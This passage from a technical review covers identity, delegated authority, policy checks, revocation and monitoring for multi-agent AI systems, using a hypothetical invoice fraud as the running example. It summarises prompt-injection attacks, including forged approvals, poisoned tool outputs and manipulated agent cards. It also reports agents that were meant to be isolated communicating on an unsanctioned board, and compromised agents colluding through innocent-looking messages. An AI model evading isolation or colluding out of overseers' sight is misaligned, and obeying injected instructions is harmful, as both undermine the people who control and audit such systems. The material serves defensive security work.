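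Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model. The system checks the identity and the claims at every critical operation, so an agent with altered code fails the check. But legitimate updates also change those signatures, so someone has to register each new version before it can work.

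A very short-lived identity can also break up an agent's history. If the Records agent restarts on another machine, it may get a new running identity but keep the same memory, and an investigator will want to follow it across the restart. *SoulAuth* (2026) therefore separates the identity of a running program from that of a lasting actor. *aiAuthZ* (2026) instead authenticates every tool call and links it to the person who most recently authorised the session.

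The company can get most of these benefits by giving each role a stable name, giving each running copy a short-lived credential, and including the invoice number in every signed message. It can then identify the role, copy and task from the log without issuing a separate credential for every invoice. It could not revoke a single task without stopping the copy running it, but losing one of five copies for a few minutes is a small loss.

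### One issuer or several

Someone has to vouch for these names. If a single issuer inside the company does this, the company has one place to register agents and withdraw their identities. But an intruder who takes over the issuer can create a valid identity for any agent, including the Payment agent. Because credentials are short-lived, an issuer outage that outlasts them would also leave the agents unable to prove who they are.

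A central issuer works less well when Northfield adds its own billing agent. The invoice company cannot inspect the processes on Northfield's machines, and a key sent to Northfield by hand could become another long-lived secret. With federation, each organisation keeps its own issuer and decides which outside issuers to accept. The invoice company would get Northfield's public keys through a channel it trusts and accept only the billing agent's name.

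A valid identity would then prove that Northfield's issuer vouched for the sender. If Northfield registers agents carelessly, the company takes on the risk, and with 200 suppliers it would have to monitor 200 such relationships. *Federating Trust Perimeters* proposes governing these relationships through a distributed ledger, a record that several organisations keep jointly. The ledger could make changes easier to follow, but it could not show that Northfield had checked its agents properly.

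Federation is difficult even within one government. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The standards were also incomplete. *AIP* reviewed four early drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and found that the authorisation section of one read "TODO Security".

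### What a signed agent card proves

Agents from different companies can find and contact one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. Each agent publishes an agent card, a document giving its name, skills, address and accepted login methods. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, no outside party confirms these details, and the card is the only basis for trust in the interactions that follow. Someone who can replace the card could, for example, direct calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks, according to AG2's developer guide *Card Signing*.

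*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recorded on 2 November that the current specification allows publishers to sign their cards but does not require it, and advises clients to verify any signature that is present. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same data. The publisher signs that data, and the client fetches the public key named in the signature and uses it to check the signature. In AG2's software, both signing and verifying are off by default.

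If signatures are optional, an attacker who can replace Northfield's card can also remove its signature, and a client that checks signatures only when it finds them will accept the unsigned replacement. The invoice company should refuse unsigned cards for anything involving payments, although some suppliers may then be unable to connect.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved this exact card, but not that the holder is Northfield. A fraudster could publish a card for "Northfield Billing" and sign it with a new key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that clients also need a policy on which issuers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked. The signature covers only the card. A2A authenticates later messages separately at each hop, using the login method listed in the card, such as an API key or mutual TLS.

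A signature also doesn't show that the card is truthful. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) identifies ten ways to manipulate cards, including misrepresenting an agent's capabilities and influencing which agent a client selects. Its strongest language-model checker caught 97.0% of the attacks inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. Such a checker may detect a suspicious description, but it cannot tell from the text whether an agent will behave as described. The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 public cards, so little is known about how signing works on the open internet.

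### NIST's unfinished project

NIST is working on example designs. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. They proposed a demonstration using existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, a common standard for access tokens. The first phase would focus on agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

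The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, puts the number at about 650 and describes a division over whether to adapt existing standards, which the larger group favours, or start afresh. NIST has also decided to cover consumer uses, where a business has little control over a customer's agent.

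Respondents to a separate NIST request on agent security more broadly also supported unique and verifiable identities. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the supporters. Some of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though NIST reached a similar view in its August post.

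NIST followed that post with its ten tenets in October. In mid-November, the project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), run by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offered a summary of the comments and still invited more. The final product will be a practice guide with example implementations, according to Biometric Update. A company building an invoice system can use existing standards now, but NIST has not yet finished a design it could copy.

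### When the right agent sends the wrong message

Authenticated messages, like signed memory records, would not have prevented the original Northfield fraud, because the false account number did come from the Records agent. A message can also gain credibility by passing through a trusted agent. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a compliance agent that reads a tool's output containing an instruction to approve all requests. It sends its approval to an orchestrator, which trusts the compliance agent and passes the approval on without rechecking it.

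Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when one agent trusts another more. In each of 19 scenes, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for its help. In one scene, a gold warehouse catches fire and an employee asks the manager for the password to rescue the gold. The experimenters set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across four models and three agent frameworks. They measured exposure, the share of conversations in which the first agent disclosed more than the task required.

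Exposure rose with trust for all four models. These are the results in AgentScope, the main framework:

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Default trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Exposure also varied by framework. With DeepSeek at low trust, it was 12% in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. At high trust the range was narrower, from 47% to 56%.

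Some of the increase was built into the experiment, because raising the trust setting also made the agent refuse requests less strictly and give more detail. The strictest scoring counted any sensitive information as exposure, which could include a password that the other agent needed in an emergency. The agents had no tools or lasting memory, and newer models may behave differently. The study therefore supports the claim that exposure can rise with trust, but it is weaker evidence of how much exposure would rise in a company's system.

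Xu, Qi and colleagues also conclude that greater trust makes agents more successful at their tasks, but their figures do not establish this. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates, and the graph they cite plots exposure. The benefit is plausible, since an agent that refuses to share anything can't collaborate well, but the study does not show it separately from the harm.

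Scenes with open impersonation led to less exposure on average (20%) than scenes with emergencies or requests outside the agent's usual work (41%). Xu, Qi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to obvious signs of hostility. Authentication can stop an impostor, but it would not stop an urgent request from a genuine colleague.

They also tried two defences. Splitting secrets among several agents reduced exposure at high trust from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. It raised exposure at low trust, partly because the scoring counted the extra messages as slight disclosures. A guardian agent that reviewed replies reduced exposure at high trust to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama-3-8B. These reductions are useful, but the remaining exposure is far too high for something like a bank credential.

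None of the conversations used authentication, so the experiment does not show whether a verified name makes an agent more trusting. The results are still a good reason not to tell the Payment agent's model that a sender is "verified and trusted". Instead, the company's ordinary code can use the verified name to apply a fixed rule, such as accepting account changes only from the review step.

Paul and Nandy tested several such checks together. Their workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system: three through user input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three by manipulating the orchestrator. They tried all 14 on a system of six agents. Even with safety instructions in the system prompts, 67% of the agents were vulnerable to at least one violation of their assigned limits, and attacks through tool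 outputs succeeded 43% of the time.

Adding four defences reduced overall injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* also gives a result for each:

- **Signed messages with provenance** reduced injection between agents by 91%. Each message carried a cryptographic record of where its content came from, which the receiver checked before acting.
- **Cleaning inputs and outputs** whenever content passed between agents or arrived from a tool reduced injection through tool outputs by 78%.
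- **Limiting each role to the tools it needed** eliminated attacks that gained extra privileges.
- **Monitoring for unusual communication** caught 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the orchestrator.

The combination is encouraging, but 4.2% of attack attempts still succeeded, and the results come from a single system. Paul and Nandy also warn that attackers who adapt can defeat individual defences more than 85% of the time, so the success rate may be higher once attackers know how the checks work.

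The 91% reduction does not separate the effect of signatures from that of provenance. Signatures can stop the Reader agent from posing as the Records agent, but the compliance agent's mistaken approval would still have had a valid signature. In the Northfield case, only the provenance would give the Payment agent's software a reason to refuse the new account number.

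## How should authority pass from one agent to the next?

A signature on the Records agent's message proves who sent it, but not what that agent may do or ask others to do. Deciding whether to permit a particular action is called authorisation. It gets harder when agents delegate, because each one then acts for another agent and ultimately for a person.

Suppose an employee asks the invoice system to settle Northfield's March invoice for £8,000. A coordinating program assigns the work. The Records agent looks up the supplier and asks the Reader agent to find the invoice in the inbox, and the Payment agent sends the money. The company could give every agent the same access token, issue a token with narrower permissions at each handover, or check every action against written rules whatever token the agent holds.

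### One token for every agent

The simplest design gives each agent a copy of one bearer token that opens the inbox, the supplier records and the bank account. If an email contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account, the Reader agent can obey it without involving the other two agents, and the bank will pay because the token is valid. Dividing the work among three agents does not limit the damage, because each agent can access all three systems.

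Developers get something like this design unless they add their own controls. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assessed LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. It considered four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, reusing a stolen token, making an agent exceed the permissions its task needs, and taking over a sub-agent that has too much access.

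They ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four attacks. None of the three claims to be an authorisation system, so the result shows what a developer has to add, not a defect in the software.

MCP partly prevented the reuse of stolen tokens but did not prevent any of the other attacks. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires servers to check that a token was issued for them and forbids them from passing tokens through to other services. A token for the company's email server would therefore not work at the bank. But the standard has no mechanism for narrowing authority when one agent hands work to another. Real deployments may also fall short of the standard. Dantuluri and Sundi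 cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication.

### Narrowing the token at each step

Attenuation means narrowing a credential each time an agent passes it on, so that it can never regain scope. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give a precise rule. A grant lists its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and the number of further handovers. A new grant may not exceed its parent on any of these limits, and must allow fewer handovers. The employee's request might produce these grants:

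| | Whole job | Records agent | Reader agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle Northfield's March invoice | Look up the supplier's details | Find the invoice |
| Operations | Read email, read records, send messages, pay, delegate | Read email, read records, send messages, delegate | Read email, send messages |
| Data | Northfield's emails and supplier record | Northfield's emails and supplier record | Northfield's emails |
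| Destinations | Other agents, the bank | Other agents | Other agents |
| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Payment agent would receive a separate grant to pay up to £8,000. If a hidden instruction now takes over the Reader agent, that agent can still send a misleading message, but any attempt it makes to pay will fail. The table also shows a drawback of the rule, which is that whoever starts the chain must hold every permission the agents below will need. The grant for the whole job should therefore belong to ordinary code, not a language model.

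A central service can narrow the authority. In OAuth token exchange, an existing standard, an agent sends its token to this service and gets back a new one for the next agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a version that replaces the token at each handover but keeps the original user's identity, so the bank's log would still name the employee.

An agent can also narrow a token without contacting anyone. *CAPMAS* (2026) builds on macaroons, a token design from 2014. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a short code *s*₀ from the token's identifier. To add a restriction such as "read only", the holder computes a new code *s*₁ from *s*₀ and the text of the restriction, then passes on the restriction and *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove "read only" because that would require *s*₀,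 which it cannot compute from *s*₁. A service that knows the secret key checks the final code by repeating the calculation.

*CAPMAS* points out that token exchange needs a network request at every handover. Macaroons avoid that delay, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that a token is extremely hard or impossible to revoke if the receiver can check it entirely by itself. The invoice company makes only a few handovers per invoice, so it can easily tolerate the delay of asking the issuer each time.

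### A broker that confines a compromised agent

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these ideas in a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handover, the broker issues a short-lived token that grants less authority than the previous one and works only for the receiving agent, which has to prove its identity. For every tool call, the broker checks the token without consulting a model and records the chain of delegation.

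The broker blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, although a broker on another machine would add network delay.

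Dantuluri and Sundi used a synthetic environment with no live language model, and the size of the improvement follows from how they built it. The first figure is the number of actions in the environment, and the second is the size of the delegated task. The more useful result is that the number of actions the sub-agent could take stayed equal to the size of its task, and would do so however many tools the company added. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker, so others cannot rerun the tests.

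The broker depends on the underlying identity checks, because a stolen token still worked if the attacker could present the victim's identity. An intruder who controls the Payment agent's process therefore gains everything that agent's token allows.

Narrower tokens would not stop the original Northfield fraud either, because the Payment agent is allowed to pay Northfield. The token helps only if it specifies the approved account number as well as the supplier, and if that number comes from a source the email could not have changed.

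Tran-Truong and colleagues found a similar limit for confidential data. In 45 attacked runs across five office workflows, agents running on a small model leaked data 84% of the time without restrictions and 20% of the time with attenuated grants. Every remaining leak came from a code-review task in which the agent had permission to post a public comment.

They prove that this must happen whenever the check ignores what a message contains. Rules that allow a harmless comment on a public page also allow one containing a secret, because the holder, purpose, operation and destination are the same. Likewise, an invoice agent permitted to email Northfield could include another supplier's prices. In a related test, a monitor that looked for the secret text stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

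*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at each handover as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The case for narrowing is still strong where agents have clearly different jobs. The Reader agent, for example, never needs to pay anyone, so the company loses nothing by removing its power to make payments.

### Checking the action itself

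A policy check is code outside the model that allows or refuses an action according to written rules. For example, the company might allow a payment only if the account is on its approved list, the amount matches an open invoice and the day's total is below a limit. When the Payment agent proposes to send £8,000 to the false account, the check refuses because the approved list still has Northfield's old account number. It would refuse the payment whichever agent the attacker had deceived.

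Louck's monitor is a check of this kind, with rules based on where memories came from. The check on Northfield's payment works without labels for the origin of memories, but only if the agents cannot edit the approved list. If that list is the supplier record that the Records agent overwrote, the check will approve the fraudulent payment.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when a policy check follows a reviewing agent that fails. In their four-agent system, a Supervisor written in ordinary code passed each task to a Researcher that retrieved information, a Validator that approved or rejected the task, and an Executor that could change a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

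Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action, three times each with two checks on and three times each with both off. With the checks on, the Executor needed a signed, single-use token for that task and permission from a separate policy before it could act.

One attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything and never consulted the model. The other left the Validator in place but put a forged approval into a document that the Researcher retrieved.

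| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Unsafe tasks that got past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Memory poisoning" | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| "Memory poisoning" | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Forged approval, with a filter | On | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

With the checks on, unsafe actions fell from 100% to 0% even though the reviewer remained compromised. This shows that the final check does not depend on the reviewer. The experiment does not show how often a poisoned memory would deceive a working reviewer, because the attack replaced the reviewer, which guaranteed its 100% failure rate.

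Safin and colleagues tested each check separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, while the signed token alone made no difference because the attacker could sign a forged approval. They ran this comparison only once through the 60 tasks, but the logic is simple, so more runs would be unlikely to change the result. They did not test attackers without the key, whom a signature can still stop.

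The 0% also depends on the main policy, which could not have made a mistake because it copied the correct answers for the 60 tasks. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and data, and again no unsafe action got through. However, the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. The experiment shows that code can enforce a good policy against a compromised agent, but it does not address how to write a good policy for a real company.

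### When the reviewer becomes too suspicious

The forged approvals never caused an unsafe action, even with the checks off. But the Validator noticed the suspicious claims and, as a result, rejected about half of the safe tasks as well. The policy check could not prevent this because it can block an action but cannot restore one the Validator has already rejected. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% with the checks on is probably noise, because the three runs varied widely.

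Safin and colleagues then added a filter between the Researcher and the Validator. It was another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that someone had already approved the task. The filter removed the forged approval in 97.2% of cases and cut wrongly blocked tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%.

The filter also made the Validator less cautious. Without the conspicuous forgery, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, all of which the policy check then stopped. A company could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but only with the policy check in place. The filter would probably do worse against subtler attacks, such as a false account number, because these forgeries contained explicit claims of approval and confidence.

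### Rules about where information has been

A policy can also take into account the path that led to an action. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, adapted mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every program on a system. Their software, SEAgent, records which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels. A tool's labels include whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its effects are and whether its output is trusted.

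One SEAgent rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that follows unverified outside content, however many agents lie between the two. In the main demonstration, a web-search agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traced the path from the search agent to the lock and blocked the command.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, 39.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary work, SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.1% of tasks that used three or more tools and none that used one or two. The 5.1% represents two tasks, in which an agent consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or make an appointment.

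These measurements used single agents. For multi-agent systems, Ji and colleagues offer only case studies, such as the smart lock, and measurements of speed and task success taken with the labels and rules switched off. The rate of false alarms in those systems is therefore unknown.

A rule against paying after reading outside content would block nearly all of the invoice company's genuine payments, because every genuine invoice arrives by email. SEAgent can prompt the user instead, and the user can choose to allow that pattern permanently. But the exception would also cover a fraudulent email from "Northfield", which would follow the same pattern. Fixed labels cause a similar problem. Labelling the shared supplier store as trusted would let the false account number through, while labelling it as untrusted would mean that every payment needs approval. SEAgent's rules can also inspect the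 details of an action, so the company would do better to write a rule about the account number.

### When a summary replaces the user's request

Some systems write the policy automatically. In Progent, for example, a language model reads the user's request before any tool runs and lists the actions the agent may take. Ordinary code then enforces the list. Nobody has to foresee each task, but the list depends on what text the model takes to be the user's request.

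That text can change in a long session, when compaction replaces the earlier messages with a summary written by a model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Anything in the summary that came from an email or a document then appeared to carry the user's authority.

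One of their tests closely resembles the Northfield fraud. A user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different account number as plain information. After a compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A policy based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while a policy based on the user's own words never allowed it.

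The summarising models were good at recognising hostile instructions. In other tests, two recent models kept the attacker's account details in 220 summaries and marked them as suspicious in 219. But they rarely marked an account number presented as ordinary data. The researchers prove a limit that explains this. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that a policy accepts an account from a genuine notice and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. For any system that sees only the text,

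*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. An attacker who copies the format of genuine notices perfectly brings *d* to 0. The policy must then accept forgeries exactly as often as genuine notices. A better summary or a more capable model cannot change that.

Under the proposed remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's own messages. The software tags these messages with a cryptographic code on arrival and copies them word for word across each compaction. A gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If a check fails, the resulting policy permits nothing.

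When the agent read the summary and the gate was on, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. With the summary presented as tool output, the agent completed 19 of the users' tasks with the gate and 18 without it, so the gate did not reduce its usefulness. The check took less than half a millisecond. But it cannot help when the user lets a document supply the important value, such as by asking the agent to pay "the account on the invoice".

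A similar loss happens whenever one agent delegates to another. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's first instruction comes from the parent agent but appears as a message from the user. An orchestrator may also summarise the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how the sub-agent can then take a properly authenticated action that is no longer connected to what the user authorised. The invoice company could attach the employee's exact, signed request to every delegated task and base the policy check on that request. The gate's designers expect their method to extend to such cases but have not tested it with several agents.

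### Who writes the policy?

All these designs depend on a person or a model correctly deciding what to allow. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of particular mistakes by changing the initial grant while keeping the enforcement code the same.

| Initial grant | Attacks that succeeded, of 45 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination, added for convenience | 30 | 0 |
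| Purpose defined too broadly | 0 | 45 |
| Permission to send left out | 0 | 45 |
| One unnecessary operation | 0 | 0 |

The mistakes that blocked legitimate work would show up on the first day, but nobody would notice the convenient extra destination until an attack, because it blocked nothing. At the invoice company, the equivalent might be a rule that lets urgent payments go to any account printed on an invoice. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend requiring confirmation before a new outside destination is added to a grant.

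Labelling also takes work. Ji and colleagues had a language model label their tools and people correct the results, and they recommend that developers do the labelling where possible. For three agents and one bank, a finance manager and a developer could write and review the rules in an afternoon. A company with hundreds of tools would have to keep updating its labels as the tools changed.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

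Suppose Northfield has been overpaid and asks the company to deduct the excess from its next invoice. A policy that allows only payments matching an invoice would block the reduced payment. SEAgent instead allows any action that no rule covers. This is convenient for harmless work, but it also allows attacks that no one foresaw when writing the rules. For payments, refusing by default is safer because an employee can handle the exceptions.

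Refusing everything outside the original request would be too strict for a general assistant. In the compaction study's sessions with two unrelated tasks and no attack, a policy fixed at the first request let the agent complete the second task in 7 of 60 cases. Writing a new policy for each request raised this to 41.

An agent may also need more access halfway through a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies how software can ask for it, a process called step-up authorisation. The software should also keep requesting the permissions it asked for earlier. This avoids interrupting the work, but it can let an agent's authority grow over a long task, when attenuation is supposed to reduce it. Someone also has to judge each request, and an attacker may have caused the agent to make it.

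### How quickly can authority be withdrawn?

When the company discovers an agent has been compromised, it has to revoke the agent's authority. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated an agent making 100 calls per unit of time and counted the calls it could still make after revocation.

| How the agent loses access | Unauthorised calls | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 units of time | 6,000 | Speed × lifetime of the token |
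| The system checks the token at intervals | 2,400 | Speed × (network delay + time between checks) |
| The issuer notifies services at once | 500 | Speed × network delay of 5 units |
| The token allows 50 uses before renewal | 50 | Number of uses |

The simulation reproduces these formulas exactly, so it illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence from a working system. It usefully shows that a short lifetime, adequate for a person clicking on a website, gives a fast agent time for thousands of actions. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity services. Even 50 unauthorised payments would be too many for the invoice system, so the company running it should check with the issuer before every payment. At 200 invoices a day, the load is negligible.

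Revocation also has to reach the agents further down the chain. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design that checks every link in a delegation chain for each request, without relying on earlier results. If the company cancels the employee's request, the Payment agent's token fails too. A plain list of permitted tools doesn't provide this protection. In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, such a list let agents finish all five actions they attempted after someone cancelled the task, while the researchers' own system blocked all five.

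Cancelling everything below a revoked grant can stop work that is still authorised. The Records agent, for example, may be working for both the Payment agent and an auditor. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link between agents, so that an agent with another valid source of authority can keep working. The Records agent would lose its permission to help with the Northfield payment but would continue its work for the auditor.

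Work already in progress is harder to stop. Suppose the Payment agent schedules Northfield's payment for Friday, and on Thursday the company cancels the task and revokes the token. The bank has already accepted the instruction and may pay without checking the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, reproduced this problem in a small software test. Scheduled actions still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. They were blocked when the service carrying them out also rejected work under the old authority. The company would therefore need a way to cancel pending payments at the bank, and should treat a payment as live until the bank confirms the cancellation.

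### If the broker fails

The company has to decide in advance what happens if the central broker stops working. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a broker that cannot get current revocation data refuses all high-consequence actions. Northfield would be paid late, which is usually better than letting a revoked agent pay a thief. Lower-risk work, such as reading invoices, could continue briefly on stored permissions.

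The broker also controls only what passes through it. If the Payment agent's machine can connect to the bank directly and an old bank key remains in a configuration file, a compromised agent can bypass every check. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend network rules that stop agents from contacting outside services directly.

An attacker who takes over the broker is a greater danger. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, the broker holds the secret that makes tokens valid, so the attacker could issue a token for any action. The experiment with the stolen signing key suggests that the company could limit the damage by running the payment policy on a separate system that does not accept a valid token as sufficient permission. The company could ask its bank to enforce part of that policy, for instance by allowing payments only to listed accounts and capping the daily total. Changing the list should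 then require an employee's own login, which no agent or broker holds.

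## What should a baseline of agent behaviour record?

A behavioural baseline can expose actions that policy checks miss because nobody thought to forbid them. But it needs a history of normal behaviour, which nobody can fill in afterwards. If the company starts logging account changes in June, it will never know how many there were in March, or how often a phone call came before a change.

Examples of rare events take the longest to collect. At 200 invoices a day, the company has a thousand examples of a normal payment within a week. But if each of its 200 suppliers changes banks about once in ten years, there will be only about twenty account changes a year, and a month of logging might record one or two. A log only records events that happen after it is switched on, so the company should choose what to record while it is still designing the system.

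### What each record could reveal

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its prompts, tool calls, use of memory, reasoning and decisions. They also warn that the resulting logs are very large and often repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. A company therefore has to know what it hopes to learn from each kind of record.

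| Record | Compromise it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their order | An agent that skips a check or uses a tool outside its job | A normal sequence that carries a false value |
| Arguments, such as payees and amounts | A familiar action aimed at a new target | Misuse of a payee and amount that are both usual |
| Who messages whom | An agent that bypasses a reviewer or contacts agents it has no reason to contact | A false statement sent by the usual route |
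| Memory reads and writes | Memory poisoning, and later actions that depend on it | An attack that starts and finishes in one session |
| Delegated authority | An agent that gathers or passes on more power than its task needs | Misuse of authority that the agent properly holds |
| Data volumes | Bulk copying of records | Theft of one password |
| Cost and timing | Loops, hidden extra work and attempts to exhaust the system | An attack that takes as many steps as ordinary work |
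| Text of messages or reasoning | Hostile instructions and false claims of approval | Plausible falsehoods and coded messages |

Most of these records would look normal in the Northfield fraud. The agents used their usual tools and routes, and processing the invoice cost no more than processing any other. The fraud would show up in the memory writes and in the payment's arguments, because this was the first payment to that account.

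Records of delegated authority should include refusals. If the Reader agent asks for a token that covers payments, the broker refuses, but the request still suggests that someone is steering the agent. The Australian guidance recommends prioritising cases where a safeguard activates or a human reviewer denies an action.

Message records usually come from the system that carries the agents' messages, so they omit anything an agent sends another way. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The invoice company should also log each agent's network connections and its writes to shared files and services.

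The text of messages is most useful alongside a record of actions. If the Records agent writes that it has checked Northfield's account by phone but the log contains no call, the mismatch is informative, whereas the message alone would look reassuring. Collusion can still go unnoticed even when the full text is recorded. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents that coordinate through a message that follows the protocol and looks harmless to everyone else.

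### Learning rules from normal traces

A detector can identify much abnormal behaviour from tool calls, their inputs and their outputs. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that reads only the logs of a gateway, a program that an agent's tool calls pass through. They chose these logs because companies often cannot see an agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments fit, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order. A detector that memorised whole traces would treat the two orders as different behaviours. TraceAegis avoids this in four steps:

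1. **It assigns each tool to a level.** A tool's level starts as its earliest position in any normal trace. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in some trace, so both get level three, and the software treats their order as interchangeable. Whenever a tool's level changes, the software updates every trace that contains the tool, and repeats this until nothing changes.
2. **It splits each trace into units.** The patient's trace becomes two units. Both begin with the keywords and the recommendation, but one ends with orthopaedics and the other with psychiatry.
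3. **It derives the constraints.** A language model works out which conditions led to the action in each unit, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics. It then merges the results for units with the same sequence of tools, so that a single rule might list knee pain and arm pain as reasons for an orthopaedic visit.
4. **It checks new traces.** The software splits a new trace in the same way and flags it if any unit has never appeared before. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this comparison.

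Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It routes each request by item, budget and purchasing method, then submits it. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, caused by illegitimate requests or hostile tool responses. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. For example, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, went to the equipment division.

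The table shows the results with five language models. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of abnormal traces that TraceAegis caught.

| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: precision | Clinic: recall | Purchasing: precision | Purchasing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
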